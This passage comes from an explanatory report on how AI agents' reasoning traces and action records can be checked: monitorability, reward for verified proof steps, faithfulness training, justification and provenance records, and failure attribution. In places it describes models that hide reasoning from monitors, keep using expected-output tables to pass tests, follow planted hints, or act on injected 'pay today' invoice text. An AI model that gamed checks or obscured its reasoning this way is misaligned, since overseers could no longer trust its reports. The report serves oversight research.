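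Rewards may not be the only cause. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can report the same measure. Results from models with different architectures and training methods could help separate the possible causes.

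### Rewarding steps that a checker accepts

A developer can also reward a trace for containing valid inferences. The reward then depends on a formal checker's result, which persuasive wording can't change.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, had a model with 7 billion parameters write each step of its reasoning in ordinary language and as a structured entry. The entry names the earlier statements that the step relies on, the rule it applies and the conclusion in formal notation. A prover then tests each step separately, and the whole attempt receives one of four rewards:

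| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format or other failure | 0.0 |

One version of the model was trained on 769 artificial logic problems and rewarded for verified reasoning steps, while the other was trained only for correct answers. Both versions answered more than 91% of the hard test problems correctly. But only 22.0% of the answer-only version's attempts combined a correct answer with valid reasoning, compared with 76.1% for the version rewarded for verified steps. On an even harder set, the figures were 11.9% and 56.1%.

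Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced these percentages by judging whether the reasoning was valid. Chen and colleagues needed a judge because the formal entries may not cover everything in the written reasoning, so a trace can earn the full reward and still contain a bad argument. When they asked the model for complete Lean proofs instead, few compiled, and those that did were typically a single call to a general-purpose procedure, with little connection to the accompanying reasoning.

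In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the model use formal tools as it reasons. It writes a step, then code for a solver or calculator, and reads the result before continuing. They had found that, in ordinary chains of thought, solvers disproved 39.3% of the steps when the answer was correct and 52.4% when it was wrong.

The model first imitated worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the final answer, the format and restrained use of tools, but not on the solver's result for each step, so it encourages valid steps only indirectly. Averaged over six sets of logic, mathematics and general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9%, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same data without formal checks. It had already reached 49.8% after imitation alone. These scores count correct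 answers and don't measure whether the steps were valid.

Two details of the method affect what its traces can show. When a formal check in a training example gave a slightly different output from the expected one, a language model rewrote the ordinary-language step to match the code's result, so their agreement was produced after the check had run. An early version of the training data also required a verdict such as "proved" after every step. Models began using the solver to confirm that A + B = C instead of adding the numbers, and their mathematics got worse, so Cao and colleagues made the checks optional.

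*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) trained smaller models on selected examples instead of with a reward. It sampled many attempts from a teacher model that writes programs for Z3, reads the results and repairs its mistakes. It kept attempts that reached the correct answer with at least one program that ran, represented the problem's content and wasn't trivial. The smaller models learned to imitate these attempts, and then to prefer them to attempts that failed or had weaker formal support.

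Ganguly and colleagues tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, four times each. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 64.1% of the problems on all four attempts before training and 91.7% afterwards. It also made fewer solver calls, and the share that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. The largest model had little room to improve, rising from 97.7% to 98.6%. Gains were greatest on problems with an explicit logical structure.

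None of this ensures accurate translation. Suppose a training problem asks whether the company may pay the 250-euro invoice, and the model writes the careless budget formula, which requires only that *some* possible fee keeps the total within 2,000 euros. The program runs, its premises are consistent, it includes all the figures and it gives the correct answer, so it could pass every filter and the model would learn to write that formula again. Only a problem like the 270-euro invoice, where the careless and correct formulas give different answers, would reveal the error.

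Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a formula keeps the meaning of a text. Most tasks have no reference formula, and even with one, no program can decide in general whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. Their measures of how well a program represents the problem are therefore proxies. Correct answers can't validate these proxies. In a separate test on five difficult benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.9% of the problems on all four attempts when it was trained to imitate examples selected with checks for content and triviality, and 40.3% when the examples were selected without those checks.

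### Training for faithfulness itself

A model can learn to write valid steps without using them to choose its action. Jia and colleagues tried to correct this without rewarding the trace. They kept the reward for correct answers but changed how the training update passes through the network. In one method, only the trace positions contribute directly to the parameter update. In another, the answer has no direct access to the prompt during the update, so the model can improve its answers mainly by making better use of its trace.

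On the arithmetic problems, all four methods made traces contain the professor's guess much more often. This measure is lenient, because it also counts traces that merely state the guessed number as a copied answer. A stronger test changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing the prompt had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, changing the trace had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt.

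On the faulty programs, three of the methods made the models much more likely to disclose in the trace that they were using a table of expected outputs, but the models kept using such tables. In a third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong ones. It followed the wrong hints about as often after the trace-only update as after ordinary training, and was equally accurate without them. When the model followed a hint, its traces disclosed this less and less under ordinary training but continued to disclose it under the trace-only update. A company using this method should therefore expect better evidence of bad payments but no drop in their number.

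For driving models, Foutter and colleagues turned their five consistency checks into a reward. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each pair of parts is consistent, such as the justification and the manoeuvre. The reward for a drive is then

reward = −(path error) + Σ log(probability that each pair is consistent)

plus a term for the format. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the resulting model's outputs passed all five checks. The figure was 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for accurate paths and 27.7% before reinforcement learning, so the reward on the path had improved the explanations indirectly. The extra reward increased the path error by about 4%.

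Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the critic's training data and scored the results, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both. In a sample of 100 traces, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the judgements. Foutter and colleagues also tested 66 scenes to which they had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. Their model recognised the hazard and responded for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with about 4.5% for the other models. If each scene counted once, that is five scenes compared with three. Passing the five checks also doesn't establish that the trace affected the path.

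Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general objective that compares a model's explanation with its behaviour on related inputs. In simplified form, training would maximise

L + λ · average of φ

where L is the ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight of consistency. For a chain of thought, one changes a factor that the trace presents as decisive and runs the model again. φ is 0 if the trace explains the difference between the two cases, and −1 if it doesn't. If the purchasing agent writes that it paid because the warehouse confirmed delivery, the trainer removes the confirmation and checks that the agent no longer pays.

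An agent that pays because of the words "pay today" could satisfy this objective by admitting that or by starting to rely on the delivery record. Either would help the company. But the test only changes factors named in the trace. An agent that pays when the goods have arrived *and* the invoice contains "pay today" could mention only the goods and still pass. Pres and colleagues also warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep the ordinary objective alongside the new one. Their method is a proposal, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

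### Whether a trained trace is still evidence

If a developer has trained an agent to produce traces that pass a test, it is unclear how much a pass still reveals about the agent. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often well-behaved agents pass than badly behaved ones:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | well behaved) / P(pass | badly behaved)

Suppose that before training, 90% of traces from well-behaved agents pass a test, and 30% of traces from badly behaved agents do. A pass then triples the odds that the agent is well behaved. If training on the test raises both figures to 95%, a pass is no longer evidence of good behavior. Baker and colleagues' result points to this risk, because their penalty changed what the monitor could read more than what the model did.

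Defenders of such training can answer that it may also change the agent. If rewarding consistency teaches most agents to act on their stated reasons, any given agent is more likely to do so, even though passing the test then adds less evidence. They can add that a proof checker rejects an invalid derivation however hard a model has trained to satisfy it, so a pass remains good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises. But that argument doesn't extend to why the agent acted, or to whether the formulas mean what the company intended.

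Jia and colleagues' method is more likely to preserve independent evidence, because it never scores what the trace discloses. The model therefore gets no reward for writing disclosures that a judge would favor, and in the mathematics experiment its traces disclosed hints that were absent from training. Leaving the trace out of the reward isn't enough by itself, though, since ordinary training also left it out and the traces became less informative.

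A developer can keep some tests out of training, for instance by varying "pay today" and the delivery record separately in invoices the agent has never seen. The results would be more independent than a score from the critic that trained the agent. But if the developer keeps retraining until the agent passes, or releases only the versions that pass, those tests gradually become training targets too.

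## Recording and passing justifications among different agents

An agent may use another agent's reasons as evidence. For example, a purchasing agent might pay an invoice because of reports from a warehouse agent that reads delivery notes and an accounts agent that tracks commitments. If the reports are ordinary prose, the purchasing agent has to work out which statements are facts, which are guesses and what each of them depends on. Several researchers therefore propose structured records, which keep facts, guesses and dependencies in separate fields that any program can read.

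### The fields of a record

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) sets out a format in which each record concerns one claim. The record contains the claim and its type (such as factual, causal or legal), the premises and evidence, the objections, the tests that failed, and a verdict. It also contains the warrants, which are the usually unstated assumptions that connect the premises to the claim. The program that writes the record marks each part of the argument as stated, elicited by a question, reconstructed, absent or contradicted, so a reader can tell which assumptions the agent gave and which the program supplied.

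The type matters because different claims need different evidence. Chang and Chang use the example of someone who argues that schools should pay for music lessons to improve mathematics results, because students who take them do better in mathematics tests. The argument contains three claims. The first, that music students score higher, is an association, which test results can confirm. The second, that lessons would *raise* scores, is a claim about an intervention. In structural causal model notation, the data give P(high score | lessons), but the claim concerns P(high score | do(lessons)). The two may differ because richer families could be more likely both to pay for lessons and to have children who do well in mathematics. The third, that schools *should* fund the lessons, is a practical claim, which also depends on the alternatives, such as tutoring in mathematics.

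Chang and Chang judge each claim separately. They provisionally accept the association if the data support it. They defer the causal claim and specify what evidence would settle it, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random. They reject the practical claim as it stands because it depends on the causal claim.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it wants to pay the 250-euro invoice today instead of at the end of the month, because suppliers that the company paid within a week delivered their next order sooner. Using some of TRACE's fields, the record might be:

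```
claim_text        Paying today will bring the next delivery forward.
claim_type        causal
causal_rung       intervention
premises          Suppliers paid within a week delivered their next order sooner.
warrants          Early payment caused the faster deliveries.  (reconstructed)
missing_evidence  Delivery times when payment dates did not depend on the supplier.
final_status      defer
```

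Perhaps the company pays local suppliers first, and they deliver sooner because they are nearby. The company's three rules permit the payment either way but don't cover its timing. Chang and Chang intend TRACE for this kind of gap. They use a plan validator to check whether a plan is well formed, and the record to examine claims the validator can't check, such as why the agent chose one option over another.

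### No lasting change without a record

Under TRACE, an agent also may not store a memory, start a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists. The program that carries out the change, such as a payment tool, must treat a missing or incomplete record as a refusal, reject records in format versions it doesn't support, and add its own decision to the record afterwards. It can rely on stored records never changing, because corrections are saved as new versions linked to the old ones.

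The verdict concerns how well the evidence supports the claim and doesn't authorise anything. The payment tool applies its own policy to the verdict, so an "accept" might be enough to release 20 euros but not 20,000.

Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with a flood rescue. Four people are waiting in an apartment building, and a planner proposes sending a boat through a short northern channel. A prediction program gives this plan a success value of 0.92, but it also gives a low score for its model's support for the forecast (0.28) and a high score for how unfamiliar the situation is (0.82). The record for the plan therefore gives the verdict "defer" and lists a current observation of the channel as missing, so the boat stays put. A separate record approves sending a drone to inspect the channel. The drone finds debris, a new version of the first record rejects the northern route, and another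 record approves a longer southern one.

The example is illustrative, with invented numbers, and the paper reports no performance results. Chang and Chang describe an experiment that would measure performance. Two identical agents would do the same tasks for several weeks, and only one would have to pass its memories through the check. They also list results that would count against the design. For instance, their eight-stage procedure would be unjustified if a single model call wrote equally good records at a similar cost.

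The rule guarantees that a record exists, but the record may be false. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a writer can fill in the fields with fabricated evidence and still pass every check. The classifier may also be a language model, and if it labelled the claim about early payment as an association, the claim would face an easier test and probably pass. A record written before the payment may also have been written after the *decision* to pay.

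### Records reconstructed after the run

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build a record afterwards, from the log of the run. Their method splits the user's goal into requirements, such as "the warehouse has confirmed delivery". For each requirement at each step, it determines three things:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
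- whether the agent's own text, such as a note or the input to a tool, supports it;
- whether something from outside the agent, such as a tool's output, supports it.

A language model proposes the answers and points to the log entries that support them. An ordinary program discards any answer whose pointer doesn't lead to a suitable entry and combines the rest into one of eight labels. If the agent pays without any evidence of delivery, the label is "ungrounded". If the warehouse's message is in the log but the agent acts as though the question were still open, the label is "missed external evidence".

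Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 logs of agents answering questions with tools. For 32 of them, a human annotator independently built a reference record from the log. The method's records matched an average of 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole record from a single prompt. An entry with any discrepancy counted as wrong, so some of the failed entries may have been partly right.

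The quality of the log also seems to matter. The average match fell to 64.4% on eight logs from a published collection that mostly records the agent's internal reasoning and shows no explicit calls to external tools. Vineis and colleagues stress that the method can explain only what the log contains.

They call accurate explanations "faithful", meaning true to the log, which doesn't settle why the agent acted. Suppose the warehouse's message is in the log, but the agent ignores delivery and pays because it read "pay today". The method would still infer from the payment that the agent treated delivery as settled, find the message, and label the requirement "externally grounded". A similar problem arises if the agent writes "the goods have arrived" in its notes without hearing from the warehouse. The method would then label the requirement "self grounded", which counts as agreement between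 behaviour and evidence, though a company would probably want a warning.

The company can use a record written beforehand to stop the payment, and the record preserves what the agent claimed to believe at the time. But the agent can influence what goes into that record. A reconstruction avoids this problem but comes too late to prevent the payment. The company could keep both and investigate payments where they disagree, such as one whose earlier record cites a delivery message that the log doesn't contain.

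### The same payment in different runtimes

Agents from different developers also carry out the same action in different ways. A coding agent might pay the invoice with a shell command, an agent built with a programming toolkit might make a tool call, and an agent hosted by another company might pay during a session on that company's servers. A company that searches its logs for tool calls would find only one of these payments.

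Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes translating all of them into a common record. The system, PCAA, leaves the existing runtimes in place and attaches to each of them at up to five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| Admissibility | PCAA allows the payment, warns about it, blocks it, or requires a simulation or an approval first |
| Opening | PCAA creates the record to which everything later attaches |
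| Assumptions | The runtime records what it relied on, such as commitments of 1,700 euros |
| Approval | If the policy requires it, the payment waits for a person |
| Closure | The runtime records the result and the evidence |

The common record identifies the agent, its goal, the type of runtime, the person who requested the action, the owner of the policy and whoever has final authority. It also describes where the action's effects end up. For a document, this includes whether the destination is public and whether the agent used a company or personal account. For a payment, it would be important to record whether anyone can reverse it.

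Runtimes also differ in how much control they allow, so a record that a manager approved the payment can mean different things. PCAA therefore assigns every action to one of four classes:

- `pre_execution_gate`: PCAA, or a control system attached to it, can hold the payment until the manager decides.
- `delegated_runtime_control`: another control system enforced the decision, and PCAA keeps the record.
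- `runtime_controlled`: the payment went through under the runtime's own control, without a firm gate for review.
- `observe_only`: the evidence reached PCAA only after the payment had run or the agent had given up.

A manager may genuinely approve an observe-only payment, but PCAA could not have held the payment if the manager had refused. If the record left out the payment's class, it would look the same as one from a system that waits for approval.

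PCAA collects receipts from people who approve actions and from the runtime at four stages: before input, before a tool runs, after it runs, and before output. It then computes a completeness score for each action:

completeness = number of expected receipts that arrived / number expected

If a hosted platform should send four receipts and sends only those from before and after the tool call, the score is 0.5. A log can't show an event that nobody recorded, but a list of expected receipts partly solves this problem by showing which ones are missing. The list can cover only actions that PCAA can detect, so a payment through an account that isn't connected to the system wouldn't show up as a missing receipt.

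Wang calls the final bundle a "proof". It contains a summary, the evidence, check results, and a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents that changes if someone edits them. A reviewer can replay the decision by recomputing the risk assessment from the stored evidence and comparing it with the original. A match is evidence that the record hasn't changed and that the same policy still gives the same answer. Unlike the machine-checked derivations that the Airlock requires, a match doesn't establish that the payment satisfies a formal specification. If the ledger lacked the morning's order of paper, the replay would start from the same incorrect total and confirm the decision.

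Unlike the Airlock's log, PCAA's records also cover actions that it blocked or that the agent abandoned.

### PCAA's perfect score

Wang tested PCAA on 96 traces, made by running 24 templates in four families of runtime: programming toolkits, gateways that handle requests to a model, hosted platforms, and systems that only report afterwards. For each trace, PCAA had to choose whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. Its accuracy was 1.000, compared with 0.583 for a set of fixed rules and 0.375 for a method that reduced each action to a single score.

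The fixed rules also caught every severe case. Their main fault was blocking too much, since only 40% of the actions they blocked should have been blocked according to the benchmark.

Wang then removed parts of PCAA. The table's third column gives the share of actions the system sent to a person, and the last two show whether the fingerprints stayed stable and the evidence bundles were complete.

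| Version | Correct decisions | Sent to a person | Stable fingerprints | Complete bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.000 | 0.292 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without destination and account details | 0.875 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without approval classes | 0.917 | 0.375 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without integrity checks | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.000 | 0.708 |

These results are weak evidence that PCAA would work elsewhere. Wang works for the company Ond Holdings and tested the paper's own implementation on a benchmark whose scenarios and thresholds remain undisclosed. The same project maintains both the benchmark and the system, so the benchmark's correct answers may reflect distinctions the developers built into PCAA. Wang acknowledges that the perfect score means only that PCAA's decisions fit the categories the benchmark was designed to test. The 96 traces are also variations on 24 situations,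 so the effective sample is smaller than 96.

The ablations show that the parts of PCAA have different functions. However, removing the destination details could lower accuracy only because the benchmark contains cases that depend on them, and outsiders can't check how common such cases are in practice. The result in the last row nearly follows from the ablation's design, since Wang removed the part that keeps the fingerprints stable.

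The average receipt completeness, only 0.516, may be the most informative figure. Wang attributes it to the mixture of runtimes, some of which report very little. Yet all 96 traces counted as ready for replay, so a company could replay a decision successfully even though about half of the receipts it expected were missing.

### When one agent's conclusion becomes another's premise

Suppose the warehouse agent reads a delivery note and reports Delivered(i) to the purchasing agent. Its conclusion depends on the assumptions that the note is genuine, that it refers to this invoice, and that "received" means the whole order arrived. If the purchasing agent receives only Delivered(i), it has no record of these assumptions.

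Logic gives a simple rule for what should travel with a conclusion. Let Γ be the warehouse agent's assumptions and Δ the purchasing agent's own premises. Then

```
if    Γ ⊨ Delivered(i)    and    Δ ∪ {Delivered(i)} ⊨ MayPay(i)
then  Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ MayPay(i)
```

The permission to pay depends on everything in Γ as well as Δ. If the warehouse later finds that the note was for a different order, an agent that kept Γ can work out which of its conclusions have lost their support, while one that kept only Delivered(i) cannot connect the discovery to the payment. Chang and Chang trace the revision history in their records to earlier work on this problem, including truth-maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief so that a program can withdraw it when a reason fails.

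Premises that are consistent within each agent may contradict one another once combined, so somebody has to test the combined set for consistency. The agents may also use the same predicate differently. For instance, the warehouse agent might write Delivered(i) when a carrier collects the goods rather than when they arrive.

Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose five agents handle the invoice: one extracts the amount, one checks the supplier, one reads the delivery note, one totals the commitments, and the purchasing agent applies the payment rule. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right with probability

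0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90% of the time. So nearly one decision in ten would rest on at least one mistake, although some of those mistakes wouldn't change the outcome. With 20 such agents, all would be right only about 67% of the time.

Errors are often not independent, especially when the agents use the same language model. With five agents, the chance that all are right still stays between 90% and 98%. It is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 90% if no two errors ever occur on the same invoice, and 98% if the errors always coincide. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

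Shared errors do more damage when the company uses one agent to check another. A second agent with the same model may misread the delivery note in the same way, in which case its agreement adds almost no evidence. Chang and Chang argue that agreement between language models deserves little weight unless new evidence accompanies it. They also argue that debate alone cannot turn purely observational evidence into a firm conclusion about an intervention. Ten agents could discuss last year's delivery times without establishing whether early payment speeds up deliveries, unless one of them contributed an experiment or a justified assumption about the causes.

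### Tracing a claim to its source

To follow a premise through several agents, their records have to use a common vocabulary. W3C PROV, a widely used standard for describing where data came from, provides one. It has three basic classes: entities, such as a document or a claim; activities, such as reading the document; and agents, which may be people or programs. Standard relations connect them. For the invoice, part of the graph might be:

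```
payment         used               delivery_claim
delivery_claim  wasGeneratedBy     reading
reading         used               delivery_note
reading         wasAssociatedWith  warehouse_agent
```

An investigator can follow these links back from the payment to the delivery note, or forward from the note to every payment that may be affected if the note is false.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to agents based on language models. It adds classes for tool executions, model calls, prompts, responses and model settings. Readers can query the resulting graph to find, for example, which input led an agent to a decision and which later results that decision affected.

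Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model scores the possible settings for the next one, and an agent chooses among them with the help of a language model. Each choice informs later ones, so a mistake can spread through a print with up to thousands of layers. The evaluation is preliminary. Souza and colleagues show that the graph can represent this process and support such queries, but the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

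A link in such a graph records that one thing contributed to another, but not whether the first supports the second. In the graph above, "used" would connect the payment to the words "pay today" in the same way as to the delivery claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends separate relations for support and influence, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Someone still has to decide when evidence supports a claim, and an agent that labels its own links can label them in its favour.

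Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, a set of tools and conventions for following a request through several programs. It divides the work into spans, each covering one operation and carrying an identifier shared by the whole request. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) applies this to agents by wrapping their methods so that each call produces an event when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It also logs requests to outside services and saves the model's reasoning where the model marks it separately from its answer. All the events share the same basic fields, so existing monitoring tools can display them together.

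AlSayyad and colleagues describe the links between these events as causal, but nesting one span inside another shows only that one operation ran during another. When logging fails, AgentTrace lets the agent continue, so a payment may go through without a record. Under Chang and Chang's rule in TRACE, the payment would have to wait. Continuing makes sense for a tool whose main purpose is to help developers find faults, because a logging problem such as a full disk shouldn't stop the business. A company that uses the log as evidence that every payment was justified would need the stricter rule, at least for large payments.

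These formats are more developed than the evidence about how well they work. The AgentTrace paper contains no experiments. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from sources through tools and memory to the final output, and that few systems are reported to protect their traces against tampering.

### Finding the agent at fault

Suppose the company pays for goods that never arrived. The purchasing agent made the payment, but the error may have begun when the warehouse agent misread a carrier's message. Finding the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong is called failure attribution.

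Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible and the decisive step. They tested three automated methods based on language models. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, strong reasoning models at the time, weren't reliable enough for practical use. Current models are much more capable and may do better than these early 2025 figures.

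Attribution is difficult partly because it is a counterfactual question, while a log records a single run. The first wrong statement may be harmless because a later agent corrected it, and the step where the failure becomes visible may have been a reasonable response to false information. If the purchasing agent received Delivered(i) with no assumptions attached, its decision to pay followed from the information it had, but someone reading only the last few steps could easily blame that agent.

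Later benchmarks and tools try to narrow the search. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, classifies errors that people found in agents' logs. Language models were also unreliable at finding these errors. Vineis and colleagues describe several systems from 2026, including AgentFixer, which looks for malformed messages and inconsistent reasoning and then suggests repairs, and another that builds a causal graph from the log and searches it for the origin of the failure. Such a graph can help show where to look, but it omits anything missing from the log, and its links may reflect only the order of events.

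A rerun would provide stronger evidence. The company could restore the state just before the suspected step, replace "delivered" with "collected by the carrier", and let the remaining agents continue. If they now hold the invoice in most runs, the misreading changed the outcome. The company would need a record of everything the later agents received, including the prompts and model settings that PROV-AGENT stores, and a test environment in which payments aren't real.

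The rerun doesn't settle who was responsible. The warehouse agent misread the message, but the purchasing agent, or the people who designed it, may have had a duty to check the claim before spending money. Under TRACE's rules, the program that acts on a record applies its own policy and is responsible for the result, even if it accepted someone else's verdict. Other companies could reasonably divide responsibility differently, such as by making each agent's owner liable for the claims that agent passes on. They would need to agree on this before connecting their agents, because a log showing who supplied a false premise doesn't establish who should have checked it.

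## What justifications cost

A company that wants its purchasing agent to justify payments can write a specification once and use it for thousands of invoices, but it has to pay for new formulas, a new proof or a new record for each invoice. Published figures mostly cover computing costs. Human work is probably the larger expense, but researchers have measured it much less.

### Writing the specification and the tool models

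Before the Airlock can check a payment, someone has to write the clauses, model the payment tool and gather evidence that the ledger will match the real account. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording all this in an assurance case, a structured argument for why the system is safe. For each assumption, the case records whether a proof supports it, a named party is responsible for it, monitoring reduces the risk, or the parties accept the risk.

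Ciliberto and colleagues don't say how long this work takes, but the time per payment depends on how often the company reuses the result. If the work took 40 hours, it would add 12 minutes to each of 200 payments, or about 7 seconds to each of 20,000. They therefore propose capability modules, which package a tool with its model and the proofs about it. The same payment module could serve contracts with different budgets.

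Even when a module is reused, each new contract needs its own clauses, and someone must check that the module's assumptions still hold. If the payment provider changes who may submit instructions, the company has to review every contract that relied on the old arrangement.

### Translating reasons into formulas

Translation is a cost of every action. As an illustration, suppose each step of a trace takes 1,500 tokens to translate and check, where a token is a word or part of a word:

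```
One action:                      6 steps × 1,500 tokens  =     9,000 tokens
200 actions:                     200 × 9,000             = 1,800,000 tokens
Justifying one action in ten:     20 × 9,000             =   180,000 tokens
```

Repairing each step once would double these figures. They would also rise if each model call had to include all the earlier steps.

The best measurements come from Sequent-Prover, whose models write programs for Z3 and revise them based on the results. The table shows averages per attempt at a problem, before and after training.

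| Model size (parameters) | Solver calls before | Solver calls after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4.10 | 2.52 | 18,970 | 12,720 |
| 9 billion | 3.41 | 2.34 | 15,690 | 11,850 |
| 27 billion | 1.90 | 1.58 | 9,510 | 6,780 |

These totals include the reasoning that solves the problem, so they overstate what the formal part adds. The largest model uses the fewest tokens, but computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so the trained 27-billion-parameter model still needs about 3.6 times as much computation per attempt as the trained 4-billion-parameter one.

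Much of the saving came from fewer mistakes. Based on the error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report, the smallest model made about 1.7 failed solver calls per attempt before training and 0.5 afterwards. This drop accounts for roughly three-quarters of the reduction in its calls.

Running an untrained model many times uses far more tokens than running a trained model a few times. On 180 problems kept out of training, 16 attempts by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model used 443,700 tokens per problem and included at least one correct answer 91.1% of the time. Four attempts by the trained model used 66,900 tokens per problem and included at least one correct answer 94.8% of the time. One correct attempt among 16 is also of little use unless something identifies it, and the untrained model got all 16 right on only 13.9% of the problems.

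Hu and colleagues tried to avoid LogicTrack's solver calls during use by training three small models on about 6,000 examples made from its traces, so that the models would notice and correct faulty steps themselves. After training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 56.8% when it used LogicTrack itself. But it scored lower, 39.2% compared with 47.2%, on a measure that weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that pass the solver's check. The training would therefore suit a company that mainly wanted better answers more than one that wanted checked reasons.

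Systems that use a language model as an auditor also need extra model calls. In VeryTrace, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the five-step invoice trace, one round would need about six calls: one to extract the facts from the request, one to translate the trace, three to audit the steps that state facts, and one to audit the conclusion. Including the calls that write and revise the trace, the total is seven if the first round succeeds and 36 if all five permitted rounds fail. Some of these calls are avoidable, because the published algorithm extracts the facts again in every round even though the request hasn't changed. Zhong and colleagues plan to add caching and to check only what has changed.

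Ordinary programs can check arithmetic with far less computation than a model needs, and in VeryTrace they also did it better. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with model audits, the success rate fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the mathematics competition (two problems out of 30) and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks, but rose by one point on the smallest.

### Finding a proof and checking it

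In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the Airlock's check usually takes much less computation than the agent's search. But even a short proof can be slow to check if it requires a long calculation. The Airlock would therefore need limits on checking time, or an agent could keep it busy with worthless submissions.

The search for a proof has no natural limit, and an agent can't know in advance how long it will take or whether it will succeed. Modules can also shorten the search. If a module already includes a proof of the most a payment can cost, the agent only has to add that amount to the current commitments. The agent can also hand the search to a separate prover, since the guarantee doesn't depend on who found the proof.

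Ciliberto and colleagues publish no evaluation of practical cost. They want one to measure:

- the time agents spend finding proofs and the Airlock spends checking them;
- how often agents reuse the proofs that come with modules;
- how many requests expire before the agent can prove them;
- the total cost, including writing the contract, running the control steps and paying for outside services, compared with other safeguards on the same tasks.

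A company could reduce the cost of finding proofs by spending more on writing modules. This would make sense for routine invoices but not for a single unusual purchase.

### Cryptographic certificates

Gabbay gives no proving times for his certificates, but his examples show how much a table's size can depend on the way a condition is written. Certifying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes a table of 1,001 entries when the definition multiplies by 2 at each step, but only 11 with his second definition, which halves the exponent each time. The invoice needs no table, only a few equations and a range check.

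Certifying that a particular language model produced an output is a much larger task. A network with 4 billion parameters performs roughly 4 billion multiplications for each token, so an attempt of 12,720 tokens involves about 50 trillion. Cryptographers have shortcuts for the repetitive arithmetic in neural networks, but the calculation is still far larger than the invoice's. The result would also establish which model produced the payment request, not whether the payment is within the rules, so a company that cares about the rules can certify the condition alone.

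Another option is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which certifies that an ordinary program ran correctly, so engineers can write the payment rules as a program instead of as equations. This saves them work but usually takes more computation, because the certificate has to cover the machine's instructions as well as the rules.

### Keeping records and reading them

Wang reports only one timing for PCAA, the system that attaches a common record to each action. It averages 0.35 milliseconds and is 0.72 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. The paper doesn't define which operations this covers. Such a short time is consistent with handling records and rules, but it can't include waiting for a person. It also doesn't include logical proof, which PCAA doesn't perform.

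PCAA sent 29.2% of the test actions to a person. At that rate, 200 actions would produce about 58 reviews. If each took two minutes, the reviewers would spend nearly two hours, while PCAA's measured time would add up to 0.07 seconds. The 29.2% rate matches the share of benchmark cases that call for approval (28 of 96), so it isn't a forecast for any real company. A company whose payments are mostly routine should need fewer reviews.

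Justifications need little storage, since 1.8 million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes, but they take a long time to read. In English, 9,000 tokens is about 6,750 words. Reading that much takes about 28 minutes at an ordinary speed, and longer if it includes formulas, which is more time than anyone will spend on a 250-euro invoice.

A formal check can shorten the reading because a person doesn't have to follow steps that a program has verified. For a solver-checked trace, the manager needs to read only the premises, their sources and the conclusion. For a proof in Lean, someone needs to understand the contract, but nobody has to read the `omega` proof. The remaining text is short but can still be hard to judge. For example, a manager who doesn't know the notation won't notice that a formula says *some* fee where it should say *every* fee.

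Reviewers may also overlook a bad premise written in plain language, such as "Suppliers send invoices only after delivering the goods". A company could find out how often this happens by planting faulty records among real ones and counting how many its staff miss.

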